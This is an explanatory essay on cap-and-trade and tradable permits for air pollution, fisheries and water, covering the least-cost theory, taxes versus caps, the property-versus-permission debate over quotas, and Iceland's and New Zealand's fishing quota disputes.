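# Tradable permits and cap-and-trade: dividing the air, fish stocks and rivers into limited shares

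## How a cap and tradable shares work

Cap-and-trade limits how much people use something that nobody owns, such as the atmosphere, a wild fish stock or a river. A public authority sets a cap on the total that everyone in the scheme may use in a given period, divides it into shares, gives or sells them to users, and lets the holders trade them. In an air-pollution scheme, the share is usually an allowance, the right to emit one tonne once. In a fishery, it is usually an individual transferable quota (ITQ), the right to a fixed percentage of each year's allowed catch. Economists often call all of these tradable permits. In *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons*, the economist Tom Tietenberg (2003) cites a 1999 OECD survey that found 75 such schemes in fisheries, nine in air pollution, five in water pollution, five in land use and three in water supply. He adds that the survey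 missed many.

### Open access

These schemes respond to open access, where anyone may use a resource and nobody may exclude others. Suppose ten boats fish the same bay and land 10 tonnes each, and running a boat costs as much as 8 tonnes of fish sell for. If an eleventh boat arrives and the average catch drops to 9.5 tonnes, the newcomer still makes a profit. But the other ten boats lose half a tonne each, so the whole fleet lands only 4.5 tonnes more, for an extra cost equal to the value of 8 tonnes. If every further boat lowers the average by another half tonne, boats keep coming until there are 14, each landing 8 tonnes and just covering its costs.

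Gordon (1954) made roughly this argument in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, tracing overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no "economic rent", meaning no surplus once the fishermen have paid for boats, fuel and labour. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, pointed out that pollution is the same problem in reverse, since the polluter puts something in instead of taking something out. The air or the river serves as a sink, a part of nature that absorbs waste. A factory keeps all the money it saves by not cleaning its smoke, while everyone downwind shares the smoke.

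Hardin's word "commons" has caused some confusion. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that common property is not "everybody's property", because a real commons belongs to a group of owners who exclude outsiders. European villagers grazed shared pastures on these terms for centuries. Where overgrazing was a risk, they gave each user a quota of animals (1 horse, 2 cows, 10 hogs and 6 geese, for instance), a practice the English called stinting. These quotas divided a cap into shares, but the shares were not tradable. Karpoff (2021) criticises Hardin for blaming free will in a crowded world and so turning to coercion, whereas earlier economists, including Gordon, had analysed the problem through property rights.

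### Why a ban on harming people settles little

One tonne of carbon dioxide does nobody noticeable harm, which makes it difficult to rely on a simpler rule that people may use the air as they like provided they harm nobody. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) describes a near-linear relationship between total emissions and warming, with a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. At that rate, one tonne warms the planet by less than half a trillionth of a degree.

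Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, added deaths from heat and cold to a standard model of climate and the economy and found that 4,434 extra tonnes emitted in 2020 cause one expected death worldwide by 2100. A million tonnes cause 226. The uncertainty is large (the low estimate is below zero, meaning that emissions would save lives on balance), and these figures assume that the world warms by 4.1°C. If governments instead hold warming to 2.4°C, it takes 9,318 tonnes to cause one expected death. So the harm from a tonne depends heavily on what everybody else emits, which the person emitting it can't control. *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions* (2025) applies estimates of this kind to individual companies' reduction targets, which involve enough tonnes to amount to whole lives.

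Philosophers have tried to rescue the no-harm rule by counting expected harm, an argument that Julia Nefsky sets out and doubts in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. On this argument, each threshold that emissions cross brings a further flood or drought. Your drive to work probably won't cross one, but it might, and a tiny chance of a very large harm can still be a substantial expected harm. Mark Budolfson replies that if your drive did cross a threshold, somebody else's would have crossed it a split second later anyway. John Broome answers that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a split second could change where a storm lands or how severe it is. Nefsky thinks this fails because the change is as likely to make the storm milder as worse. There is still a small possibility that global emissions peak exactly at a threshold, in which case every drive counted.

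Nefsky then considers two imaginary drivers, Ms. Lavish, who takes her SUV out for fun most Sundays, and Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If the expected harm of one trip is too small to matter, Lavish does nothing wrong. If it is large enough to make Lavish's Sunday drive wrong, Green's drive is wrong too, because the two trips can emit the same amount. Bressler's figures seem to favour the view that every tonne counts, but this is partly because the model uses a smooth curve of deaths against temperature, so any extra tonne adds to the predicted deaths.

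A rule that judges each act separately permits nearly everything or forbids nearly everything. Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to respect boundaries, meaning the approximate causal separation between a living system and its surroundings, but shared air and water have no obvious boundary of this kind. Under a cap, the test is whether total use stays within the limit and whether each user holds enough shares, so nobody has to trace a particular tonne of pollution to a particular victim.

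### The yearly cycle of a scheme

The authority first sets the cap. The cap has to be lower than what people would otherwise use, or the shares will be worth nothing. In a fishery, the cap is the total allowable catch (TAC) for the season. The authority then creates the shares and uses a registry to record who holds them.

The regulator then allocates the shares by auctioning them or giving them away, often in proportion to past use. People dispute whether free allocation is fair, but Tietenberg found that it had so far been necessary for political support, since existing users, unlike future users, can often block a scheme.

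During the year, the authority measures use. The US scheme for sulfur dioxide, the gas behind acid rain, required every covered power company to install and pay for continuous monitors. In several countries, the preparatory work of building an accurate registry exposed errors in older emission records.

At the end of the period, each emitter surrenders one allowance for every tonne it emitted, and the authority cancels them. An emitter that falls short faces a penalty. In the sulfur scheme, it paid a substantial fine and forfeited enough future allowances to make up for the excess. With a fine alone, a rich emitter could pay to exceed the cap. Tietenberg warns against making penalties as steep as possible, since regulators may hesitate to impose them and offenders will appeal them.

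An emitter with allowances left over can sell them or, where the rules permit banking, keep them for a later period. Banking shifts emissions to later years without raising the overall total. This suits pollutants that accumulate, known as "stock pollutants", so *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* recommends banking for them. Environmental groups have bought sulfur allowances and retired them so that nobody could emit those tonnes.

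An individual transferable quota (ITQ) runs on a slightly different cycle because the holder keeps it from year to year and only the catch it allows changes. A 2% quota lets the holder catch 20 tonnes of fish when the total allowable catch (TAC) is 1,000 tonnes and 16 tonnes when the TAC is 800.

### Two plants and 120 tonnes

Suppose two plants emit 100 tonnes each and a cap limits their combined emissions to 120 tonnes, so together they have to cut 80. The cost of cutting one more tonne, called the marginal abatement cost, is €a for plant A and €3b for plant B, where a and b are the numbers of tonnes each plant has already cut. A's tenth tonne therefore costs about €10 and B's about €30. Adding up the cost of every tonne gives a total of €a²/2 for A and €3b²/2 for B.

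If the regulator orders each plant to cut 40 tonnes, A spends €800 and B spends €2,400, for a total of €3,200. The last tonne costs A €40 and B €120. If A cut one more tonne and B one fewer, total emissions would stay the same and the two plants together would save almost €80.

Now suppose each plant gets 60 free allowances and may trade. B will pay up to €120 for an allowance, and A will accept anything above €40. They keep trading until cutting the next tonne costs both the same, which happens when A cuts 60 tonnes and B cuts 20. The price is then €60. A emits 40 tonnes and sells its 20 spare allowances to B, which emits 80.

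| | Equal cuts of 40 | Cutting cost with trade | Allowances at €60 | Net cost with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | €800 | €1,800 | receives €1,200 | €600 |
| Plant B | €2,400 | €600 | pays €1,200 | €1,800 |
| Both | €3,200 | €2,400 | €0 | €2,400 |

Both plants gain, A by €200 and B by €600, and emissions are 120 tonnes in either case. If the regulator had auctioned the allowances at the same price, the plants would have paid it €7,200, a big difference to their owners. But A would still cut 60 tonnes and B 20, and the cuts would still cost €2,400.

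### The least-cost result

The economist W. David Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, started from a finding by Kenneth Arrow. One can in theory create a market for every harm that one party does to another, but each market would have only one buyer and one seller, and so no competition. Allowances under a shared cap avoid this problem because every emitter needs the same allowances.

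Montgomery proved that the market then reaches the cap at the lowest total cost of abatement, whoever receives the shares at the start. The reasoning is short when only the total matters. Let c(e) be what it costs a plant to hold its emissions down to e tonnes, p the price of an allowance and x the number of allowances the plant got for free. The plant wants to minimise

c(e) + p(e − x).

The plant will cut emissions until cutting one more tonne would cost exactly the permit price, p. The value of its initial permits, px, does not depend on its emissions, e, so x affects the plant's wealth but does not affect its emissions. Every plant faces the same p, so they all stop at the same marginal cost, and no further trade between them could save money.

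The proof assumes that firms minimise their costs and that the market is competitive, meaning no firm is large enough to move the price. It also assumes that x doesn't depend on what the firm does now. If a plant expects more free allowances next time because it emits more today, it has a reason to keep emitting. Trading must also be cheap, or worthwhile swaps won't happen.

For many pollutants, it also matters where they are emitted. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, explain that Montgomery's full result concerns licences to pollute at particular places. The regulator sets a maximum concentration at each of several points, and a plant needs licences for every point its smoke reaches, in proportion to how much arrives there. This gives the least-cost outcome from any starting allocation, but a plant may have to trade in many markets at once.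 Montgomery also examined simple licences to emit, with the condition that no trade may worsen the air at any point. Under that condition, trading gives the least-cost outcome only from some starting allocations. Krupnick and colleagues showed that it does so from any starting allocation if trades may worsen the air at a point as long as it still meets the standard. Permits for carbon dioxide don't need rules about location, because a tonne warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted.

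The regulator needs very little information for any of this, and doesn't have to know what abatement costs at either plant. As Krupnick and colleagues remark, a regulator that knew every plant's costs would hardly need a market. The theorem does not show whether 120 tonnes was the right cap.

### A tax fixes the price instead

A tax of €60 per tonne would have produced the same cuts in the example, because Plants A and B would each cut emissions until cutting another tonne cost €60. According to *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of pollution pricing, William Baumol and Wallace Oates established in 1971 that a tax achieves a given cut at the lowest total cost, a year before Montgomery did so for permits.

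If the regulator misjudges the cost of cutting emissions, a tax keeps the price fixed and lets emissions change, while a cap keeps emissions fixed and lets the price change. For example, if every tonne costs €30 more to cut than expected, A cuts only 30 tonnes and B only 10 under the €60 tax, and emissions come to 160 tonnes. Under the cap, emissions stay at 120 tonnes and the price of an allowance rises to €90.

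Which mistake is worse? Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, answered this in 1974 with a formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about marginal cost. C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises with each further tonne cut, and B″, which is negative, is how steeply marginal benefit falls. If marginal benefit falls more steeply than marginal cost rises, Δ is negative and the quantity is the better instrument. Uncertainty about benefits does not affect Δ unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs.

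In the two-plant example, C″ is €0.75. If each tonne does €60 of damage regardless of how many are emitted, the tax is still right after the surprise, and the cap wastes €600 by forcing cuts that cost up to €90 a tonne to avoid €60 of damage. If the 121st tonne kills a lake, the cap is clearly better. Weitzman's illustration is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would get the cheapest planes into the air, but perhaps too few of them.

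Climate change seems to provide arguments for both a tax and a cap. A single year's emissions add little to what is already in the atmosphere, so the damage from one more tonne hardly changes within that year, which favours a tax. Over a century, however, Bressler's curve of deaths against temperature keeps getting steeper, which makes a firm limit on total emissions look more attractive.

Weitzman compared setting a price with giving each producer a separate order. One advantage he saw in prices was that they leave the cuts to whoever can make them cheaply. Trading gives a cap the same advantage, but *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the things traded are not perfect substitutes, as with smoke released in two different towns.

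A cap also works well when conditions change or someone manipulates prices. In *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, Kranz (2026) proposes certificates for imports of strategic goods. If a foreign government secretly subsidises its exports, the certificate price rises enough that the importing country still meets its target for home production, whereas a tariff set in advance would let the extra imports in.

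Governments have seldom used either instrument in its pure form. *Prices versus quantities*, a later chapter on the same choice, attributes the many hybrids to political and administrative necessity, and finds that they sometimes lose part of the original advantage. A cap with a price ceiling is one such hybrid. Once the price reaches the ceiling, the authority sells as many extra allowances as emitters want, so the scheme works like a tax and no longer limits total emissions.

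## Should a share be property or a permission?

When an authority lowers a catch limit or an emissions cap, quota holders can catch fewer fish and firms get fewer allowances. Whether they have grounds to complain depends on whether a share is property or a permission. Some economists want shares to be as secure as land, because people look after what they own. Others regard a share as permission to use a public resource, and think the public must be able to reduce shares when the resource is in trouble.

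### The case for property

The property view starts from Gordon's finding that open fisheries earn no rent. In the bay described earlier, boats keep arriving until there are 14 and each only covers its costs. If the average catch per boat rises by half a tonne for each boat that stays in port, a single owner seeking only profit would send out seven. They would land 80.5 tonnes instead of 112, leaving a surplus worth 24.5 tonnes after costs.

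Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, gave a more general reason. Ronald Coase had argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and people could trade their rights, resources would go to the same efficient use whoever held the rights at first (unless shifts in wealth changed what people wanted). But bargaining has costs, and Demsetz thought they were highest under open access. Suppose a farmer offers to pay an engineer to stop damming a stream. Two people can settle the matter if the land is private, but if anyone may use the land, the engineer can't promise that nobody else will build the dam.

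Demsetz's evidence came from Indigenous hunters in eastern Canada. Before the fur trade they hunted mainly for food, and nobody owned hunting land. Once furs became valuable, families around Quebec began to mark off territories, which were fairly stable by the mid-eighteenth century. Some families on the Labrador Peninsula divided theirs into quarters, hunted a different quarter each year and kept a reserve in the centre. No such rights appeared on the south-western plains, where the animals wandered widely and had little commercial value. Many fish stocks, and all smoke, also move across wide areas.

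Ownership also gives people a reason to consider the future. Demsetz called a landowner a "broker" between present and future users, because the land's price today depends on what people expect it to yield later, even after the owner's death. Under open access nobody has this role, and people not yet born can't bid for themselves.

In *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968), John Dales applied the idea of property rights to pollution. He wanted the rights to be transferable so that the public authority's target could be reached "at the smallest possible total cost to society" (quoted in Cole, *Clearing the Air*, 2000). He did not think economics could choose the target.

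Fisheries economists went further and asked what makes a right strong. In a collection by Scott, Arnason and colleagues, Anthony Scott follows fisheries from open access through licences to property, and picks out duration, exclusivity and transferability as the characteristics that matter. Arnason (2022), in *On the impacts of strong user rights in fisheries*, adds security, and explains that in everyday language a strong right is one that "cannot be taken away or reduced". Arnason's index of the quality of a right has roughly this form:

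Q = S × E × D × (w₁ + w₂T)

S, E, D and T score security, exclusivity, durability and transferability from 0 to 1, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Because the first three scores multiply, a right that the government may cancel tomorrow scores low even if it is exclusive and has no end date. A right that the holder can't sell can still score above zero. Arnason and Runolfsson (2022) report in *Strong User Rights in Fisheries* that many fisheries have moved substantially toward stronger rights in recent years.

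### How a secure share could make its holder care

Suppose a fisherman holds a 2% quota, which is 20 tonnes when the TAC is 1,000 tonnes. Suppose also that if the fleet lands only 900 tonnes this year, the larger stock will support a TAC of 1,010 tonnes in every later year. The fisherman gives up 2 tonnes now and gains 0.2 tonnes a year. If other investments earn 5% a year, and fish prices and fishing costs stay the same, the extra catch is worth 0.2/0.05 = 4 tonnes today, so the fisherman should support the cut.

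The conclusion depends on each feature of the right. Without exclusivity, newcomers would take the extra fish. Transferability matters to a fisherman retiring next year, because a buyer will pay more for a quota that yields 20.2 tonnes than for one that yields 20. The effects of duration, security and the return on other investments are easiest to see in numbers.

| The holder's position | Catch given up now | Value today of the extra catch |
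|---|---|---|
| Safe, permanent quota; money earns 5% elsewhere | 2 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| Quota ends after five more years | 2 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes |
| 10% chance each year of losing the quota | 2 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes |
| Safe, permanent quota; money earns 15% elsewhere | 2 tonnes | 1.3 tonnes |

Only the holder in the first row gains from the cut. A government that threatens to cancel quotas to preserve its flexibility may therefore lead fishers to oppose conservation.

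Holders seem to value security. *The Value of Secure Property Rights* compares ITQ fisheries around the world and finds that stronger rights go with higher quota prices and lower dividend-price ratios. This ratio is what a quota earns in a year divided by the price of buying it outright, so it is high when buyers fear that the earnings won't last. The finding supports the view that holders look ahead, though quota prices alone can't show whether holders treat the fish any better.

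### The case for permission

Tietenberg describes tradable permits as a way of rationing access to the commons, a more modest idea than ownership. Cole, a law professor, argues that all environmental regulation asserts a kind of property right, since a state that limits smoke is treating the atmosphere as the public's. When the state issues allowances, it gives firms part of that public right, which they can trade to find the cheapest cuts in emissions. It keeps the rest, so it can set the total and change it later. Congress kept this power over sulfur dioxide by stating in the law that an allowance is not a property right.

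The legal scholar Carol Rose, in *Common Property, Regulatory Property, and Environmental Protection*, calls tradable allowances "state-created private rights". Rose doubts that the state will choose the right total at the outset. Regulators have usually taken past use and reduced it by an agreed percentage, which is easy to understand and seems roughly fair, but need not match what the resource can bear. Natural stocks also fluctuate with weather, currents and predators, so managers may have to adjust quickly. Rose (2015), in *Liberty, Property, Environmentalism*, nonetheless considers property approaches to climate change important and feasible, with pitfalls already familiar from land, minerals, wild animals and water.

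The economist Daniel Bromley is much more hostile. In *Rights-based fisheries and contested claims of ownership* (2016), he objects that owning a quota is different from owning fish. He sees a right as the ability to call on the state to enforce a duty on other people. An ITQ holder can demand that other firms not interfere with a certain catch, but has no such claim over fish still in the water, which most coastal states regard as theirs. In this respect an ITQ is a little like a copyright, which stops others from taking the income from a book but doesn't guarantee any income.

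Bromley also dismisses talk of "perfect" property rights. A standard list of the eleven elements of full ownership, by the legal scholar A. M. Honoré, includes a ban on harmful use. But this point can also be used to defend treating quotas as property. If landowners can have secure property and still obey limits, calling a quota property need not put it beyond regulation.

### Testing the stewardship argument

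Bromley's main economic objection, in the last row of the table, is that secure ownership doesn't stop an owner from depleting a fish stock. If the stock grows more slowly than money invested elsewhere, the owner can profit by fishing it down, perhaps to extinction, and investing the proceeds. The conservationist Aldo Leopold watched private landowners in Wisconsin ruin their own land. The objection is most serious for slow-growing species. It doesn't prove that the state would do better, since a minister facing an election may be even less patient than a fisherman.

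A second weakness is that a quota does little to deter its holder from cheating. Suppose the fisherman with the 2% quota secretly lands 2 extra tonnes. On the same assumptions, the whole fleet loses 0.2 tonnes a year, but the fisherman bears only 0.004 tonnes of that annual loss, worth 0.08 tonnes today. So a quota can give a holder good reason to vote for a lower TAC but almost no reason to obey it. The Cato Institute's *Fencing Oceans*, which favours ITQs, acknowledges this weakness and ranks a share of the harvest below a right to all the fish in a territory.

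Arnason (2012), in *Property Rights in Fisheries*, finds that individual transferable quotas (ITQs) can greatly improve the efficiency of fishing but are not enough to set the best total allowable catch (TAC), make the best use of the ecosystem or settle conflicts with tourism, mining and conservation. Arnason hopes that quota holders will act as a group, since together they have an incentive to manage the ecosystem for the long-term benefit of their fishery. This is plausible for a few dozen firms fishing one stock, but harder to imagine for thousands of holders with different plans, some of them deep in debt.

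An emission allowance gives its holder even less reason to care about the state of the air. It permits one tonne whether the air is clean or filthy, and the holder has no control over the air. If the authority in the two-plant example lowers the cap from 120 tonnes to 100 and gives each plant 50 free allowances instead of 60, the price rises from €60 to €75. Plant A's net cost rises from €600 to about €940 and Plant B's from €1,800 to about €2,810, so both have reason to lobby against the change, however much good it does. A firm with a large stock of banked allowances might welcome a tighter cap, but only because its allowances would gain value, whether or not the air improved.

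The economist Robert Stavins distinguishes environmental quality from fish. Environmental quality is a pure public good, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others out, whereas a fish that one person lands is no longer available to anyone else. A holder of fishing quota receives a fixed share of any growth in the catch, but a holder of allowances receives no special share of any improvement in the air. Demsetz acknowledged this difficulty in 1967, conceding that a market settlement may cost too much where smoke from an industrial district affects many homeowners.

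The case for trading allowances therefore has to rest on Dales's argument about cost. Rose expects tradable allowances to suit pollution better than fishing, because removing a pollutant rarely harms anything else, so a simple rule about tonnes of one gas works reasonably well. Removing one species can disturb everything that eats it or competes with it. If Rose is right, shares give their holders the most reason for care in fishing, where simple shares are least suited to the ecosystem.

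### Security against adjustability

Regulators want to be able to shrink the rights that holders want kept intact. Cole compares an allowance that the government may cancel to a leasehold, which people still buy, though for less than a freehold. If the right were completely insecure, its price would fall to about zero and the market would disappear.

Rose says New Zealand's first fishing quotas were for fixed quantities, and that managers soon realised that cutting the total allowable catch (TAC) would bring claims for compensation. The country switched to percentages, so each holder's tonnage falls when the TAC does. Rose considers the change a real loss of security, and it surely is one for someone borrowing money to buy a boat.

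But a percentage may be the better form of property for stewardship. If the state must compensate holders whenever the stock declines, taxpayers carry the risk and holders have less reason to worry about the fish. A secure percentage leaves that risk with the holder. Similarly, an emissions authority can honour every allowance it has already issued and issue fewer the next year. Span, in *Of TEAs and Takings*, examines an alternative in which the government guarantees compensation for allowances it confiscates. This protects investors but makes every later cut more expensive.

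Rights in older commons involve the opposite trade-off. Swiss villagers could put no more sheep on the common pasture than they could feed through the winter, and irrigation communities adjust each farmer's water to the season. Such rights closely match natural conditions, but they are hard to sell to strangers and may not withstand sudden demand from outside. Rose reports that local people in Madagascar once hunted radiated tortoises only for occasional feasts, then began taking as many as they could when foreign collectors started to pay for them. If a tradable cap were enforced, the same demand would raise the price of a share without raising the total catch.

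### Where the two views part

Supporters of property expect holders of secure quotas to press for a total allowable catch (TAC) that follows scientific advice, because their quotas lose value when the stock collapses. Supporters of permission expect these holders to fight cuts. A fair test would compare similar stocks under strong and weak rights. A TAC that stays closer to scientific advice where quotas are secure would support the property view. The permission view would look better if holders of secure quotas delay cuts through lobbying or lawsuits, while authorities that can revoke quotas act sooner.

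A secure share protects holders against a government that wants to hand out more fish before an election, but it also obstructs one that has learned the old catch limit was too high. Daniels argues in *Emerging Commons and Tragic Institutions* that people's values change too, and that institutions which once made sense can then become rigid and block reform. The choice depends on which failure happens more often. Frequent cancellations and inflated caps would be a reason to strengthen shares, while a record of necessary cuts abandoned because holders would have to be compensated would be a reason to weaken them.

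Both sides need to measure use, but they disagree about how much holders will help. If ownership makes fishermen guard the stock, they should report cheats and accept inspectors willingly, and unreported catches should fall as rights get stronger. The calculations above suggest that a holder acting alone has little reason to be honest. Measuring emissions depends even more on the state. Rose points out that a polluter may not know what is leaving its own chimney, and that governments can spread the cost of the science over many sources.

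The last disagreement is over what the cap leaves out. A quota counted by weight tempts crews to throw small fish overboard and keep the more valuable large ones, a practice called highgrading. Crews may also kill species for which nobody holds a quota. Rose calls this "too much property", because people look after what is owned at the expense of the rest. Regulators can add rules about discards, other species or where a share may be used, but every condition makes a share harder to sell. Arnason's view would gain support if quota holders negotiated protection for habitats and unowned species without an order from the state, and Rose's would if those species declined while the target stock was well managed.

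## Objections to selling shares or giving them away

Whether a share is property or a permission, the authority has to allocate it to someone, and critics have objected both to selling shares and to giving them away. Auctions and fees can settle complaints about who got the shares and at what price, but not objections to trading itself.

### Paying to do wrong

The medieval Church sold indulgences, which promised sinners less punishment after death. Goodin (1994), in *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, compared pricing pollution to this trade. *Market Based Solutions* summarises an earlier version of the argument, in which one complaint is that a government doesn't own the nature it sells, just as the Church had no power to sell God's forgiveness. Goodin also objects that payment can't turn a wrong into a right.

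The objection that a government can't sell the right to pollute because it doesn't own the air would also rule out ordinary emission limits. A government that orders a factory to emit no more than 50 tonnes is letting it emit 50 tonnes for free. If not owning the air means the government can't sell its use, the government can't give that use away either, and only a total ban on emissions would be acceptable.

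The political philosopher Michael Sandel raised a moral objection to tradable permits in a December 1997 New York Times article, *It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute*. Governments had just agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for cuts abroad. Sandel distinguished a fine, which carries blame, from a fee, which is only a price. A rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and cheerfully pays the fine treats it as a fee, and we think worse of the hiker for it. Sandel feared that permits would likewise remove the blame from pollution, and that rich countries would buy their way out of a sacrifice everyone ought to share.

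Economists including Steven Shavell, Robert Stavins and Eric Maskin wrote to the newspaper to disagree. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* later rejected the claims that pollution is inherently immoral and that selling permits unfairly favours the rich. Sandel came to accept part of this in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). He grants that emitting carbon dioxide isn't wrong in itself, since we all do it when we breathe out, but says it is wrong to emit too much as part of a wasteful way of life. This concedes a lot to cap-and-trade, because somebody has to decide how much is too much, and a cap sets that limit.

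There is some evidence that prices can remove stigma. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, some of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended. Unlike a cap-and-trade scheme, however, the centres set no limit on total lateness. If allowances removed the stigma of polluting, polluters would want to emit more and the price of an allowance would rise, but total emissions would stay the same as long as the authority enforced the cap.

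The loss of stigma could still do harm in other ways. Spash (2010) worries that emissions trading will crowd out voluntary action. A binding cap can itself make such action pointless, because a household that saves electricity out of conscience may only free an allowance for someone else. People who no longer see pollution as wrong may also be less willing to vote for a lower cap.

A good part of the unfairness of letting the rich buy their way out comes from how the authority hands out the allowances. Suppose Nefsky's Ms. Lavish needs allowances for her Sunday drives. If the authority gave everyone an equal number, she would have to buy some from people like Ms. Green, who would earn money by driving little. If it gave them all to oil companies, both women would have to pay the oil companies. Lavish may drive just as much in either case, but different people would get her money.

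Caney and Hepburn (2011), in *Carbon trading*, also consider objections about ethics, justice and effectiveness, and find that only those about distributive justice hold up. They argue that these objections justify reforming carbon markets, not abolishing them. Someone could still object that certain duties are personal, and that we don't let the rich hire substitutes for jury service. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so cutting emissions seems closer to paying taxes than to serving on a jury.

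### Free allowances and electricity bills

A power company that gets its allowances free can still charge customers as if it had bought them. Suppose a coal plant emits one tonne for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and allowances trade at €20. Every megawatt-hour uses up an allowance the company could have sold, so the company will generate only if electricity sells for €20 more than before. If this is the last plant needed to meet demand, it sets the price for the whole market. Customers then pay €20 more for every megawatt-hour, even for power from nuclear stations, which emit nothing.

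Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) estimated in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* that European power companies passed on between 60% and 100% of the value of their allowances. In a 2008 report for the conservation group WWF, the consultancy Point Carbon forecast windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion between 2008 and 2012 in Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy and Poland. Point Carbon assumed allowance prices of €21 to €32, but prices later fell well below that range, so the real gains were probably smaller.

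Companies have a claim to some compensation if they built their plants before anyone expected a cap, but giving them all the allowances for free pays them far more than they lose. Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky (2010) modelled a national US scheme and found that giving away less than 15% of the allowances would generally be enough to protect profits in the most vulnerable industries.

Since 2013 most power companies in the EU have had to buy their allowances at auction, while many manufacturers still get free ones to discourage them from moving production abroad. Auctioning sends the money to governments, which can return it to households. It doesn't make electricity cheaper, because a coal plant that uses a €20 allowance gives up €20 whether it bought the allowance or got it free. Nuclear stations keep their gain from higher electricity prices in either case.

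### Iceland's fishing quotas

In the 1980s Iceland gave fishing quotas to boats based on their catches in the previous few years. Two fishermen, Erlingur Haraldsson and Örn Sveinsson, had a boat but no quota of their own. In 2001 they told the government that they would fish without one, did so, and were convicted. They complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights.

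In views adopted on 24 October 2007, the Committee accepted that quotas were a legitimate way to protect fish, and that favouring established boats might have been reasonable as a temporary measure. But Iceland had made the privilege permanent, and holders who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quotas instead of returning them to the state to be given to newcomers on fair terms. A majority of the Committee found this discriminatory, and asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review its system. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow up of the Human Rights Committee on individual communications* (2008) records the finding as discrimination in the business of commercial fishing quotas.

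The views are not binding like a court judgment, and some Icelanders doubted the reasoning. One commentator told the Inter Press Service that the conclusion was clear "even if the argumentation is somewhat lacking". The economist Thorvaldur Gylfason thinks Iceland could have avoided the problem by charging for quotas. He notes in *From Natural Resources to Human Rights* that as early as 1975 a foreign economist had urged Iceland to regulate its fisheries by price. Iceland's Supreme Court found the quota system discriminatory and unconstitutional in 1998, but upheld it in 2000.

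Iceland later introduced a fee on catches, and in March 2025 its government proposed to raise it. The new method would value cod and haddock at Icelandic fish market prices, and herring, mackerel and blue whiting at Norwegian prices. Ministers said this would have brought in another ISK 10 billion in 2024, roughly doubling what the companies paid, according to Iceland Monitor's *Proposed changes could have yielded an additional ISK 10 b last year* (2025). The ministers called it a fairer division of the profits from a national resource and promised to spend the money in rural areas, mainly on roads.

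Parliament debated the bill for 160 hours. The government then used a rarely invoked rule to end the debate, and the bill passed on 14 July without a single opposition vote, according to Iceland Monitor's *Fishing Fee Bill approved* (2025). WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country* reports that the state receives 33% of fishing profits and the companies keep 67%. The industry put the burden at more than 70% of profits for some companies, according to Baird Maritime's *Iceland enacts new fishing fees amid strong industry opposition*.

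The law took effect in November 2025. *Auglýsing um veiðigjald 2026* (2025), published in the official gazette Stjórnartíðindi, sets the 2026 fee on cod at ISK 50.79 a kilo. FiskerForum reported that during the dispute, groups of small-boat owners and operators without quota offered to pay ISK 100 to 150 for each kilo of cod the state allotted them. These offers suggest that quota holders still keep a good deal of the value, but they are weak evidence. They came from people making a political point, and a boat with spare capacity will pay more per kilo for a few extra tonnes than a whole fleet could pay for its entire catch.

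The fee is still disputed. In October 2026 Guðmundur Kristjánsson, who runs the fishing company Brim, said that fees had fallen since 2025. *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári* (Gunnarsson 2026) reports his complaint that the formula is too unpredictable for anyone to dare invest. The government must report to parliament on the law's effects by the end of 2027.

A late fee also tends not to fall on the people who got the windfall. Suppose a free quota earns €1,000 a year and its first holder sells it for €20,000, which gives the buyer a return of 5%. If the state then permanently takes a third of the earnings, the quota is worth only about €13,300 at the same rate of return. The buyer loses almost €6,700, while the seller, who paid nothing, keeps the €20,000. Much of Iceland's quota has changed hands since the 1980s, so the companies have a point when they say they already paid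 for it. This is a good reason to charge from the start, but a weaker reason never to charge, since buyers knew that the state could change the rules.

### The Māori fisheries settlement

New Zealand gave away fish that other people had a claim to. The English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, promised Māori "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their fisheries. In 1986 the government handed out ITQs based on recent commercial catches. It had already pushed many part-time fishers out of the industry, including many Māori, so they had no catches to count. Goodin's objection to selling what is not yours applies much better to this case than to the atmosphere.

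Māori groups went to court and in 1987 won orders that stopped the government from extending the system to more species. In an interim settlement in 1989, the government agreed to transfer 10% of the existing quota to Māori. Under the full settlement in 1992, it paid NZ$150 million towards a half share for Māori in Sealord, a large fishing company with a lot of quota. It also promised them 20% of the quota for any species it added later. In return, the settlement extinguished Māori claims to commercial fishing rights.

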